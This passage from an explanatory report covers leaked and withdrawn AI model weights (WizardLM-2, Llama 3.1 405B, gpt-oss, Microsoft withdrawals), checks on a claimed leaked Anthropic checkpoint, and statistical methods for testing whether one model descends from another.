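Mistral also had more to lose from a quarrel with hobbyists, who tested and promoted its free models. A campaign of takedowns would have turned some of them against it. By asking for credit, Mensch got the company's name onto a model that the press was comparing with GPT-4. The leak's low commercial cost and the value of goodwill explain the difference from Meta's response better than any legal doubt does, but this is a guess about Mistral's motives.

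Mistral's tolerance didn't amount to permission. sophosympatheia told users that the company "has been cool about it so far", but advised them to use Midnight-Miqu only for private purposes.

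## Models that escaped just before or after an official release, 2024 and 2025

Mistral had not planned to give Miqu away, but other developers have lost control of weights they meant to publish. The files of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared online about a day before the official release in July 2024. An early copy like this is a weight leak until the developer releases the model. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it, but other people had already copied it. This case differs because the researchers had published the model under a licence that let anyone copy it.

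### WizardLM-2 and the missing test

A Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia announced three WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024. The team trained the largest, which had 141 billion parameters, from Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had released for free the week before. In the team's own comparisons, this model performed only slightly worse than a recent version of GPT-4.

Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), quoting a report in The Information, explains that the board tests whether a model can do harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM team had skipped this step. A Hugging Face user noted that the weights had been gone for about 20 minutes and asked whether they would come back. The team's account apologised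 for having "accidentally missed" the toxicity test. The team had not released a model for months and didn't know the new process. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the model again.

The model had been online long enough for people to copy it. The largest version is about 282 GB at 16 bits per weight and takes more than six hours to download at 100 megabits a second, though a rented server can be ten times faster. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, takes 19 minutes at 100 megabits a second. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people put their copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. One of them, alpindale, who had also made the first PyTorch version of Miqu, posted a copy as *WizardLM 2 8x22B*. In July 2026 that copy was still up and had 9,808 downloads in a month, more than Midnight-Miqu had in early 2025.

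The hosting company OctoAI soon arranged its own test. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how OctoAI's partner Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts, most of them meant to provoke replies such as insults, threats and sexual remarks, and had another model judge the replies. OctoAI reported a score of 98.33 out of 100 for WizardLM-2, 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was based on, and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an official Mistral chat model.

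That last figure seems to be a mistake. The other two scores are plain averages of nine category scores, and the same average for the Mistral chat model is 98.49. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about as well as an ordinary chat model, and much better than its parent, which had no chat training. It failed two of 50 adversarial prompts, while the other models passed all 50.

OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had an interest in a good result, and a test for abusive language can't show whether a model would help with a cyberattack. But according to OctoAI, Reddit users clamoured for the files because they presumed the model was toxic, and the scores don't support that presumption.

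Microsoft doesn't seem to have reissued WizardLM-2. In July 2024 the team publicised a paper on the methods behind it, but the team's account had not announced a new release by about April 2025. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and there is no public record of the company asking hosts to remove the copies.

### Whether people could lawfully share it

alpindale's copy carries the Apache 2.0 licence, as does a copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on Hugging Face, whose uploader wrote openly that Microsoft had taken the original down. Under Apache 2.0, anyone may copy, change and redistribute the material, even for profit, provided they pass on the licence and mark the files they have changed. The licence text calls the copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Microsoft could stop distributing WizardLM-2, but it couldn't cancel the rights of people who already had it,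 or of those who got it from them.

Sharing the copies was probably lawful, though this has not been tested in court. Microsoft could have argued that the licence was never valid because the team had no authority to publish without the board's approval, but that argument would have been hard to win. Courts often hold a company to what its staff appeared to have authority to do, and outsiders saw a Microsoft team releasing a Microsoft model, with no way to know that it had missed an internal step.

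### Llama 3.1 405B, a day early

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, sent that day, reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* put the download at about 763.84 GB and added that the Hugging Face repository had already disappeared.

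The size is about right for the real model. Its 405 billion weights take 810 GB at 2 bytes each. Many programs count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes, and by that count 763.84 GB equals about 820 ordinary gigabytes. A forger could have padded a file to that size, but anyone in doubt could compare the files with Meta's a day later.

The model's benchmark results leaked at about the same time as its weights, and some writers confuse the two leaks. The investing site Longport traces the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That page was probably the source of the benchmark results, not the weights, which were far too large for GitHub.

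Hobbyists often say the Hugging Face upload was named "miqu-2", after the Mistral leak. The name is plausible but unconfirmed, as neither GenAI360 nor NewBeeNLP identifies the repository. If the name is right, the upload was probably deliberate, because someone preparing an official release is unlikely to have chosen it. NewBeeNLP supposed instead that the owner had failed to make the repository private in time.

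Very few people could have used the early copy. A standard AI server with eight 80 GB graphics cards has 640 GB of graphics memory, too little for the 16-bit files. Meta's official release included an 8-bit version for this reason. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* quotes the company as saying this version could run "within a single server node". Anyone who downloaded the early copy had to quantize the model or find a second server. At 100 megabits a second the download takes 18 hours, so many people downloading the leaked files would still have been waiting when Meta published the official ones.

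Those who succeeded got a short preview of a very good model and avoided the form on Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) page, where users must accept the licence and share their contact details. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 it tracked at the time of release, and 169th of 248 in 2026.

Meta made no known public comment. It had sent takedown notices over the first LLaMA in 2023, but a notice would have done little this time, because the model would have been free to download anyway by the time a host acted on it.

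### The early sight of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. A few days earlier, around 1 August, users had noticed repositories with those names on Hugging Face, under the accounts yofo-deepcurrent and yofo-wildflower. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that OpenAI staff belonged to the accounts and that the repositories soon disappeared. By then users had saved screenshots and a configuration file for the larger model.

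A configuration file is a short list of settings, such as the number of layers, and contains none of the weights. It takes a moment to copy, while the larger model's weights, at roughly 60 GB, take about 80 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Copies of the weights from those days don't seem to have circulated.

On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the story ran under the headline "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face". In a copy of the thread on frontpage, a site that republishes the forum, one reader suggested replacing "Leaks" with "Accidentally reveals", and another suggested "accidentally on purpose".

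Most of what people worked out from the file was right, as a comparison with OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and the specifications in NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025) shows:

| Detail | Before the release | In the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, larger model | 36 | 36 |
| Experts per layer, larger model | 128, with 4 active | 128, with 4 active |
| Total weights, larger model | 120 billion, from the name | 117 billion |
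| Vocabulary | "Huge" | 201,088 tokens |
| Attention | Uses a sliding window | Alternates between full attention and a 128-token window |
| Smaller model | No experts, according to one commenter | 32 experts per layer, with 4 active |

(With a sliding window, a layer looks back over only the most recent tokens, which saves memory on long texts.)

The number of active experts was the most useful detail for hobbyists. Each token passes through 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, so processing it uses only 5.1 billion of the model's 117 billion weights. The model needs a lot of memory but runs much faster than its size suggests.

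The commenter on Hacker News wrongly called the smaller model "dense", meaning that it uses every weight for every token. It uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights per token, so a dense model of the same size would need nearly six times as much calculation. The saved configuration file described only the larger model, which may explain the error. TAO Daily wrote that the release might be hours away, but OpenAI waited until 5 August.

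OpenAI joked about the leak in its announcement by giving gpt-oss-120b a prompt that said details about the model had leaked and asked how many experts it had per layer. The model called its browsing tool 28 times and found the answer in an article about the leak.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the repositories became visible. Before the launch, it had arranged for more than a dozen outside companies and projects, including Hugging Face and llama.cpp, to support the models from the first day. This kind of preparation means putting files and settings where outsiders can test them, and one wrong privacy setting can make them public.

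### Microsoft's later withdrawals

Since WizardLM-2, Microsoft has withdrawn other open models, and hobbyists have put copies back online. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech generator, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the text-to-speech code because, according to its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". According to the *vibevoice-models* upload on Hugging Face, Microsoft also removed the weights of the largest version that day.

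Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the open-source MIT licence, which permits redistribution. One person who reposted the weights on Hugging Face cited the licence and told any rights holder who disagreed where to send a DMCA complaint. The argument is probably sound, but slightly weaker than the one for WizardLM-2, because the MIT licence, unlike Apache 2.0, isn't explicitly irrevocable.

The best-documented case from 2026 is Mage-Flow, a family of image models with 4 billion parameters. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) says that six checkpoints for generating and editing images were released on 22 July. Microsoft took them down about a week later. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that the official pages returned errors and that users were sharing mirrors, but gives no reason for the removal. M-vdBerg posted one mirror, *Mage-Flow*, relying on the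 MIT licence and offering to delete the copy if a rights holder asked. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 GB of memory, so it runs on a good home graphics card.

A copy that leaks before release can soon be checked against the official files, but after a withdrawal those files are gone and verification depends on what people saved beforehand. M-vdBerg states that the mirror is identical to Microsoft's upload, but the checksums supplied to support this also come from M-vdBerg. The line meant for the official version number still contains a placeholder.

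SceneWorks' *Lens-Turbo* has a similar gap. Lens-Turbo is a fast version of Lens, another Microsoft image model. The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale* reports that Microsoft had released Lens under the MIT licence. After Microsoft removed Lens-Turbo, SceneWorks rebuilt it from a copy held by a group called Comfy-Org, then compared its weights with Comfy-Org's and found them identical. That shows SceneWorks copied the files correctly, but it doesn't independently confirm that Comfy-Org's copy matches the one Microsoft published.

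### Lost timing and lost safety checks

NovelAI was selling access to the files it lost, but Meta and OpenAI were about to give theirs away, so they lost little beyond control of the announcement. WizardLM-2 spread before Microsoft had tested it for toxicity. If the test had found a serious fault, Microsoft could have fixed the next version but not the copies already in circulation.

A model can also leak before its safety testing is finished. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity data to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company decided to release the weights partly because these altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. A leak a few days before the launch would probably have come after all the testing, but if the weights had leaked before this work was done, OpenAI would have learned of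 any danger too late to keep the model private.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) discusses staged access, in which a developer lets a limited group use a model before releasing the weights to everyone. Problems can then emerge while the developer can still hold the model back. This works best if the early users run the model on the developer's own servers. Meta gave LLaMA's files to selected researchers and Mistral gave Miqu's to selected customers, and both models seem to have leaked from those groups.

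## Numbat, November 2026: a claimed leak under test

Hobbyists could check the early copy of Llama 3.1 405B against Meta's release, but they have no official weights to compare with a leaked, unfinished model from a company that keeps its weights private. By 1 November 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had published files and claimed in *numbat* that they were a checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, copied before its pretraining was complete.

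Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face is known to have said publicly whether the files are genuine. The uploader didn't explain how the files got out, writing only, "Can't say more than what's already in the repo." The remaining test is whether the files contain anything a hoaxer couldn't have made.

### What the uploader claimed

According to burner22, the model has 114 layers and about 14 trillion parameters, roughly 35 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It supposedly has 1,224 experts and uses 48 of them for each token, plus one that works on every token. The weights fill 772 files totaling 7.72 TB. The account also offered a tokenizer, the last 400 or so steps of a training log, a file of test results and two Python files that run the model.

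The uploader called the checkpoint "mid-pretraining" but placed it at step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, or 93 per cent of the way through. Like the first LLaMA, such a model wouldn't yet follow instructions. The uploader's description is plausible, but it would also give a hoaxer an excuse for strange answers.

Under the heading "Why believe this?", burner22 pointed out that Numbat was a real Anthropic codename. But the name had been public since March, when Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* mentioned that engineers had found references to an unreleased model called Numbat in the code. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not expose any weights, so knowing the name doesn't suggest access to them.

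The uploader also argued that the architecture was what people would expect of such a model. But outsiders don't know Anthropic's design, so they can only compare the files with a guess. The claimed design combines Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, with multi-head latent attention, which keeps a compressed record of each one. Researchers had published both methods, and a hoaxer could have taken them from the code of open models.

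The remaining arguments were about consistency. The files, their index and the number of tables all agree, and every 4-bit weight can be converted to an ordinary number and back without changing. Random data would pass these tests too. All 16 possible 4-bit patterns are valid weights in this format, so random bits would also convert correctly, and the program that writes the files can also write a matching index.

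The Hugging Face upload *leviathan-19t* shows that a file's internal consistency proves little. Its 19 trillion weights are all zero, yet it passes the checks built into safetensors, the file format that Numbat also uses. These checks require each file to be exactly as long as its header implies, with no gaps or overlaps between the tables.

burner22 also supplied two commands for "verification". One counts the tables in the first file, and the other prints the total size recorded in the index, a number that the uploader had put there. Neither looks at a single weight.

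### Whether the size adds up

The claimed size is at least coherent. Numbat's weights are in NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling number, as 0xsero, in *NVFP4 deep dive*, describes. A block therefore takes 72 bits:

(16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per weight

7.72 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 4.5 = 13.7 trillion weights

Hugging Face's listing of the model at 6.8 trillion parameters does not disprove the claim, despite a popular objection that it does. The site adds up the table sizes declared in the file headers and never reads the weights, according to *vacuum-16t*, the description of a separate model whose weights are all zeros. Numbat's headers give these sizes in bytes, and each byte holds two 4-bit weights, as a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models* explains. The 13.7 trillion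 weights would therefore take up 6.86 trillion bytes, very close to the site's figure.

(The scaling numbers take up another 0.86 trillion bytes. If the site counted those as well, a complete set of files should have come to about 7.7 trillion, and the lower figure could mean that some files hadn't arrived yet. The uploader said they were still uploading.)

Numbat's "8-bit precision" label isn't a contradiction either. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, a genuine 4-bit model, has the same label beside one for 4-bit precision.

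But a hoaxer can do this arithmetic too and make the right number of files to match the story. The format is no evidence of origin, since Red Hat (2026) has converted open models of widely varying sizes to NVFP4 with a publicly available tool. The uploader, burner22, wrote that Anthropic's evaluation team had made this copy to run on Trainium2, an Amazon chip, but NVFP4 is an NVIDIA format released with its Blackwell chips, according to Hackster's *Every Little Bit Counts*. This mismatch is slightly odd but does not disprove the uploader's account, because Anthropic could have converted the numbers as it loaded them.

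Publishing 7.72 TB also doesn't take much money. Hugging Face's upload system sends identical blocks of data only once, so the maker of *vacuum-16t* published 8.25 TB of zeros by sending about 692 kilobytes. Anuragog311 complained in *Spam* that another all-zero model was wasting storage, and the model's maker replied that its nearly 10 TB of files took up only 28 MB on the site's servers.

Random numbers don't repeat, so a hoaxer who used them would have to send all the data, which takes about 17 hours at a gigabit a second. Reusing one random block would save time but leave exact repeats, which are easy to find and should be almost absent from real weights.

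### Matching the output of a random-number generator

A stronger objection to Numbat is that parts of its files match the output of a random-number generator. Computers normally calculate "random" numbers, like the starting noise in the Asuka test, from a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers again. Heiss (2026), in *Generating universes within universes with a single seed*, gives the example of Minecraft, a game that builds its worlds from random numbers. If a hoaxer filled the files this way, anyone who finds the seed can produce the same "weights" without downloading them.

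To look for a match, a checker picks one table from the files, preferably one stored at 16 or 32 bits, because quantization discards detail. The checker then tries to regenerate it by guessing the seed, the software library, the spread of the values and the order in which the hoaxer's program filled the tables. People often choose seeds such as 0, 42 or 1234. If the table is in 4-bit form, the checker rounds the regenerated numbers the same way before comparing them.

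The choice of library matters because each has its own random number generator. A user on the PyTorch forum set PyTorch's seed but drew the numbers from another library, NumPy, and got different ones every time. A checker who tries the right seed in a different library won't find a match.

A long match can't be luck. Even if each 4-bit value had a one-in-four chance of agreeing by accident, the chance of 100 in a row agreeing would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Trying many seeds hardly changes this. NumPy's older generator accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, which one processor core can try in a day at 20 microseconds each.

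The meaning of a match depends on where it occurs. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training starts, and a genuine checkpoint could still contain a few that training never changed, such as the entries for tokens that never came up. Matches there would not suggest a fake, but matches in the main tables of many layers would show that those tables are fake, because 1.8 million steps of training would have changed the starting numbers.

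If an accuser names the table, the generator and the seed, others can repeat the comparison in minutes. Otherwise, readers have to trust the accuser much as they had to trust burner22. Failing to find a match wouldn't rule out a hoax, though, because a hoaxer can use a seed too long and unpredictable for anyone to find by searching.

### What training leaves in the numbers

Other tests look for the effects of training and don't require the seed. Suppose a table has 1,024 rows of 4,096 random numbers, centred on zero with a typical size of 0.02. Treated as a vector, each row has a length close to 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28, and almost every row comes within 4 per cent of that. In a trained table the lengths usually vary much more, because training enlarges the rows that the model relies on.

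A table's *singular values* are a more sensitive test. They measure how strongly the table stretches its input in different directions. For a large random table they fall within a band that a checker can calculate in advance:

lowest ≈ 0.02 × (√4,096 − √1,024) = 0.64

highest ≈ 0.02 × (√4,096 + √1,024) = 1.92

Training strengthens the directions that carry useful patterns, so a trained table normally has some singular values well above the band. Rounding the weights to 4 bits adds some noise but doesn't remove values that stand out this clearly.

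The easiest test to understand uses the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Training gives related words, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 meaning they point the same way and 0 meaning they are unrelated. Two random lists of 8,192 numbers typically score within about 0.01 of zero, while related words in a trained model score much higher. Numbat came with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so a checker could look up hundreds of such pairs.

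NVFP4 also allows a quick test for crude fakes. Its 4-bit values run from −6 to 6, and the usual conversion picks each block's scaling number so that the largest weight becomes 6 or −6. Nearly every block should therefore contain one of those two values. If a hoaxer simply wrote random bits, each weight has a 2-in-16 chance of being 6 or −6, and about 12 per cent of the blocks will have neither:

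(14 ÷ 16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.12

None of this requires downloading the full 7.72 TB. The header at the start of each file gives the position of every table, so a program can request only the bytes it needs. A list of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16 kilobytes.

A careful forger could pass some of these tests. Converting ordinary random numbers with a standard tool would put a 6 or −6 in the blocks, and the forger could deliberately stretch a few directions. Tables copied from an open model would pass all four tests because their weights were trained, though a test of descent from a known model could expose the copy. If the tables fail, Numbat is a fake, but passing would show only that somebody trained the weights, not that Anthropic did.

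### Running a stranger's code

Running the model would be a better test, but burner22's program is a dangerous way to do it. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header, so opening one doesn't run any code from the uploader. Some older PyTorch files can contain commands that run when someone loads them. The two Python files are ordinary programs and can do anything a program can. Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't run code from a model's page unless the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". One of burner22's two loading methods turns it on, and the other runs the same Python code directly.

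Once running, such code can normally read whatever the user can, including documents, saved passwords and the keys to online accounts. Numbat's code may be harmless, since a new architecture does need new code. But a supposed leak from Anthropic is good bait, and the people most likely to try it are programmers with valuable keys on their machines.

Attackers have used a similar lure. In May 2026 an account posing as OpenAI put a fake privacy tool on Hugging Face with a copy of OpenAI's description. Martinez (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face*, reports that it became the site's top trending model within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads. Despite its popularity, the tool was unsafe. Its loading program fetched software that stole information from Windows computers, until the security company HiddenLayer exposed it.

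Leaving out Python files doesn't remove the risk entirely. In late November, a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face found malware hidden in the chat templates of five models (Linford, 2026, *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*). A chat template is a short script, stored with the model, that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. If the program that reads it doesn't restrict what the script can do, a malicious template can run commands on the user's computer. All five models were GGUF files, the kind hobbyists use most, and had 2,428 downloads in total before Hugging Face disabled them. They were a tiny share of the repositories, but the scan would have missed any malware it couldn't recognise.

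A cautious checker would read Numbat's code without running it, then write a separate program to load the weights. Alternatively, they could run the supplied code on a disposable machine with no internet connection, personal files or passwords. The tests on individual tables don't need any of the uploader's code.

### What 7.72 TB demands of a hobbyist

burner22 wrote that it would take about 85 Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights. The figure is reasonable, as it works out at 91 GB per chip and each has 96 GB of memory. A hobbyist might instead own a DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI work that has 128 GB, according to NVIDIA. Holding Numbat would take 61 of them, before allowing any memory for the calculations.

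Many hobbyists can't check even models much smaller than Numbat, because the files are too big. In *Chunjiang-Intelligence/DeepSeek-v4-Fable model is this legit?*, a user of NVIDIA's forum asked whether an upload was really a DeepSeek model trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The files came to 299 GB, a twenty-sixth of Numbat's size. That was more than the user's hardware could run, so the user asked whether anyone else had tested the model.

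Its listing showed 5,846 downloads in a month, but these can't all have been complete copies, which would have totaled 45,000 TB. The figure is better evidence of curiosity than of use, since even *vacuum-16t*, which can't do anything, had 827 downloads.

A hobbyist could still test the whole model without 85 chips. The layers work one after another, so a program can load the first from disk, run a page of text through it, save the results, and load the next layer in its place. The average layer takes 68 GB, which fits in one DGX Spark. The program has to read all 7.72 TB once, which takes about 18 minutes at 7 GB a second. Downloading the files first would take a week at 100 megabits a second.

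At the end, the program has the model's prediction for every token on the page. A model that gives all 131,072 tokens equal probability needs 17 bits to encode each one, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A large trained model typically needs only a few bits on ordinary prose. If Numbat needed close to 17 bits, it would be worthless whatever its origin. A good score would be harder to interpret, since a hoaxer can pad a small working model with trillions of weights that have no effect. But if Numbat predicted text better than any open model, a hoax would be difficult to believe.

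burner22's description includes no sample of the model's writing. Everything offered in its place was either public already or easy to make, and a 14-trillion-parameter theft from Anthropic is a far less ordinary event than a hoax. Numbat is therefore probably a fabrication, though the weakness of the uploader's case doesn't prove it.

Even if the files were genuine, almost nobody could use them at home. By the uploader's figures, each token passes through 49 of 1,225 experts, or 4 per cent. If nearly all the weights are in the experts, each token uses about 550 billion weights, or 309 GB. A machine that has to read them from the same fast storage would take about 44 seconds per token, and more than three hours to write a 200-word answer.

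## Technical tests of where a model came from

Showing that Numbat's weights came from real training would not reveal who trained them. A provenance test looks for evidence that one model descends from another, so the tester needs a second model to compare with the suspect. A tester who has both sets of weights, as anyone could with Miqu and Llama 2, can compare them directly. If one of the models runs only on a company's servers, as Mistral Medium did, the tester can only send it prompts and study the answers.

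### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest comparison uses cosine similarity (1 for two lists that point the same way, about 0 for unrelated ones). The full formula is:

cosine similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₃B₃ + …) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Suppose three weights in one row of the original model are 3, −1 and 2 (in hundredths), and further training changes them to 3, −1 and 3. The products of the matching weights add up to 9 + 1 + 6 = 16. The lengths are √14 and √19, which multiply to about 16.3, so the similarity is 16 ÷ 16.3, or 0.98. A model trained from scratch might have −1, 2 and 3 in the same row. The products add up to −3 − 2 + 6 = 1, both lengths are √14, and the similarity is 1 ÷ 14, or 0.07.

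Three numbers can agree by luck, but a row in the largest Llama 2 has 8,192 of them, far too many for that.

A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's because fine-tuning starts from those weights and usually changes each one only a little. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and training doesn't make them similar, even on the same text. One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. A feature in row 12 of one model may therefore be in row 9,000 of another.

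Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a formal test. They take the same table from the same layer of both models and calculate the cosine similarity of every row in one with every row in the other. A program then gives each row a partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In related models, row 1 should pair with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on. In unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle. A rank correlation measures how well the order has survived:

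r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of rows. If four rows pair up in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.8. The last step is to convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers. Each p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this high if the two models had independent random starts. Four rows would fall into perfect order by luck once in 24 tries on average, but for the 28,672 rows in a layer of the largest Llama 2, the chance is negligible.

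Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs. It distinguished two versions of Vicuna when each was compared with Llama 2. Version 1.5, which Vicuna's makers built on Llama 2, gave the smallest p-value the software could represent. Version 1.1, built on the first LLaMA, gave 0.16, which is too high to suggest a relationship. The first LLaMA itself gave 0.60, so Llama 2 seems to have been trained from scratch.

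They also trained two models on the same data, but with different starting weights and the text in a different order. The test did not wrongly classify the models as related.

A single similarity score for the whole model is less reliable. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, calculated it for five descendants of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Cosine similarity to Llama 2 |
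|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.0000 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 1.0000 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.6863 |

Code Llama would be classed as an unrelated model under the 0.8 cut-off that Tong and colleagues used. Yet Zhu and colleagues' test gave it the smallest possible p-value, the same as Vicuna 1.5. Long retraining had made each row less similar to its original but had not changed the order of the rows.

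A thief who knows about the test can defeat the basic version by shuffling the rows, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues' second test is harder to defeat. Each unit has a row in two tables, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both rows. The test therefore matches units between the two models twice, once for each table, using the values the units produce on sample text, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. When the researchers replaced blocks of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time with newly trained ones, the test still identified the model as related to Llama 2. The p-values are no longer guaranteed to be exact, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed as valid p-values should be.

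This version can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had kept from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it made a smaller one. The same approach would suit Miqu's frankenmerges, or a supposed leak padded with layers from an open model.

### Traces of the random start

Tong and colleagues looked for a fingerprint that a model has before any training. An untrained model's weights are random, but they are fixed once drawn, so the model already picks some tokens more often than others. The researchers gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token it ranked first to come next. About a fifth of the vocabulary accounted for 80 per cent of the choices, and changing the random seed changed which tokens were picked most often.

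Training changes these preferences almost completely. The correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was only about 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But this was still higher than expected by chance, and a test with enough inputs can detect it.

The SeedPrints method requires both models' weights. The tester feeds both models the same random vectors in place of real tokens, so neither model can have been trained on these inputs. For each model, the tester lists the output positions with the lowest average scores, then keeps those on both lists. At each of these positions, the tester ranks the inputs by the score they produced and measures how far the two models' rankings agree. The method counts the models as related if their rankings agree more than random numbers would, with a p-value below 0.01.

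Tong and colleagues trained four small models from different seeds on the same 10 billion or so tokens, in the same order. Their method, SeedPrints, matched each trained model to its own starting weights and to none of the others they tried. After they trained one model further on computer code, SeedPrints still recognised it, while four rival methods did not. One of those methods, whole-model cosine similarity, had fallen to 0.585.

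SeedPrints loses this advantage on most real derivatives. On a benchmark of 58 public models, it scored 0.992, while two simpler methods that compare weights scored 0.994 and 0.995. A score of 1 means that the test ranks every related pair above every unrelated one. For Code Llama, SeedPrints gave a p-value of 0.002, which is below the limit but is much weaker evidence than the row-matching test provides. The method is therefore most useful for checkpoints from early in training and for models that someone has retrained heavily on very different text.

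### When the tester can only send prompts

Model Provenance Testing needs no weights at all. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a fine-tuned model often still picks the same next token as its parent. They send both models a large set of short random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation. (Almost any model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so that answer is no use.) They then calculate how often the two models agree:

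agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

No fixed percentage proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure the suspect's agreement with a set of control models that are not its parents. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 40 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 per cent. The gap is about eight times what chance variation would typically produce:

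(0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 8

The candidate has to beat every control by a statistically significant margin. Each extra control adds another chance of a fluke, so the requirement gets stricter with each one. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be 0.005 or less, instead of the usual 0.05.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 100 derived models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 383 with fewer than 1 billion. They gave the program no suspected parent, so it had to find the right one among 10 base models in the first collection and 57 in the second. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parent-descendant links it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true descendants (recall).

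More prompts improved recall but reduced precision:

| Prompts | 1–4 billion parameters: precision | 1–4 billion: recall | Under 1 billion: precision | Under 1 billion: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With few prompts, only strong resemblances are statistically significant, and those usually occur because one model was derived from the other. With more prompts, weak resemblances between models that merely had similar training data also become significant. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the tester named the suspected parent in advance.

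The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller, more varied ones. A medical model will resemble another medical model more than a general one, so a tester who uses only general controls can mistake a shared subject for a common origin. The method also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model's answers to avoid detection. None of the models tested was close to Miqu's size.

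### Testing whether two models are the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) deals with a narrower problem, which is how a customer who pays a hosting company for a particular open model can check whether the company is running it unchanged. The paper applies a two-sample test to answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, to check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

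In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia article, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each side. They scored two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both had the same token. The test compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

distance = average within A + average within B − 2 × average between A and B

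If the average similarity is 0.30 within one set of answers, 0.28 within the other and 0.25 between the two, the distance is 0.08. To check whether that distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers into two new sets at random many times, recalculating the distance each time.

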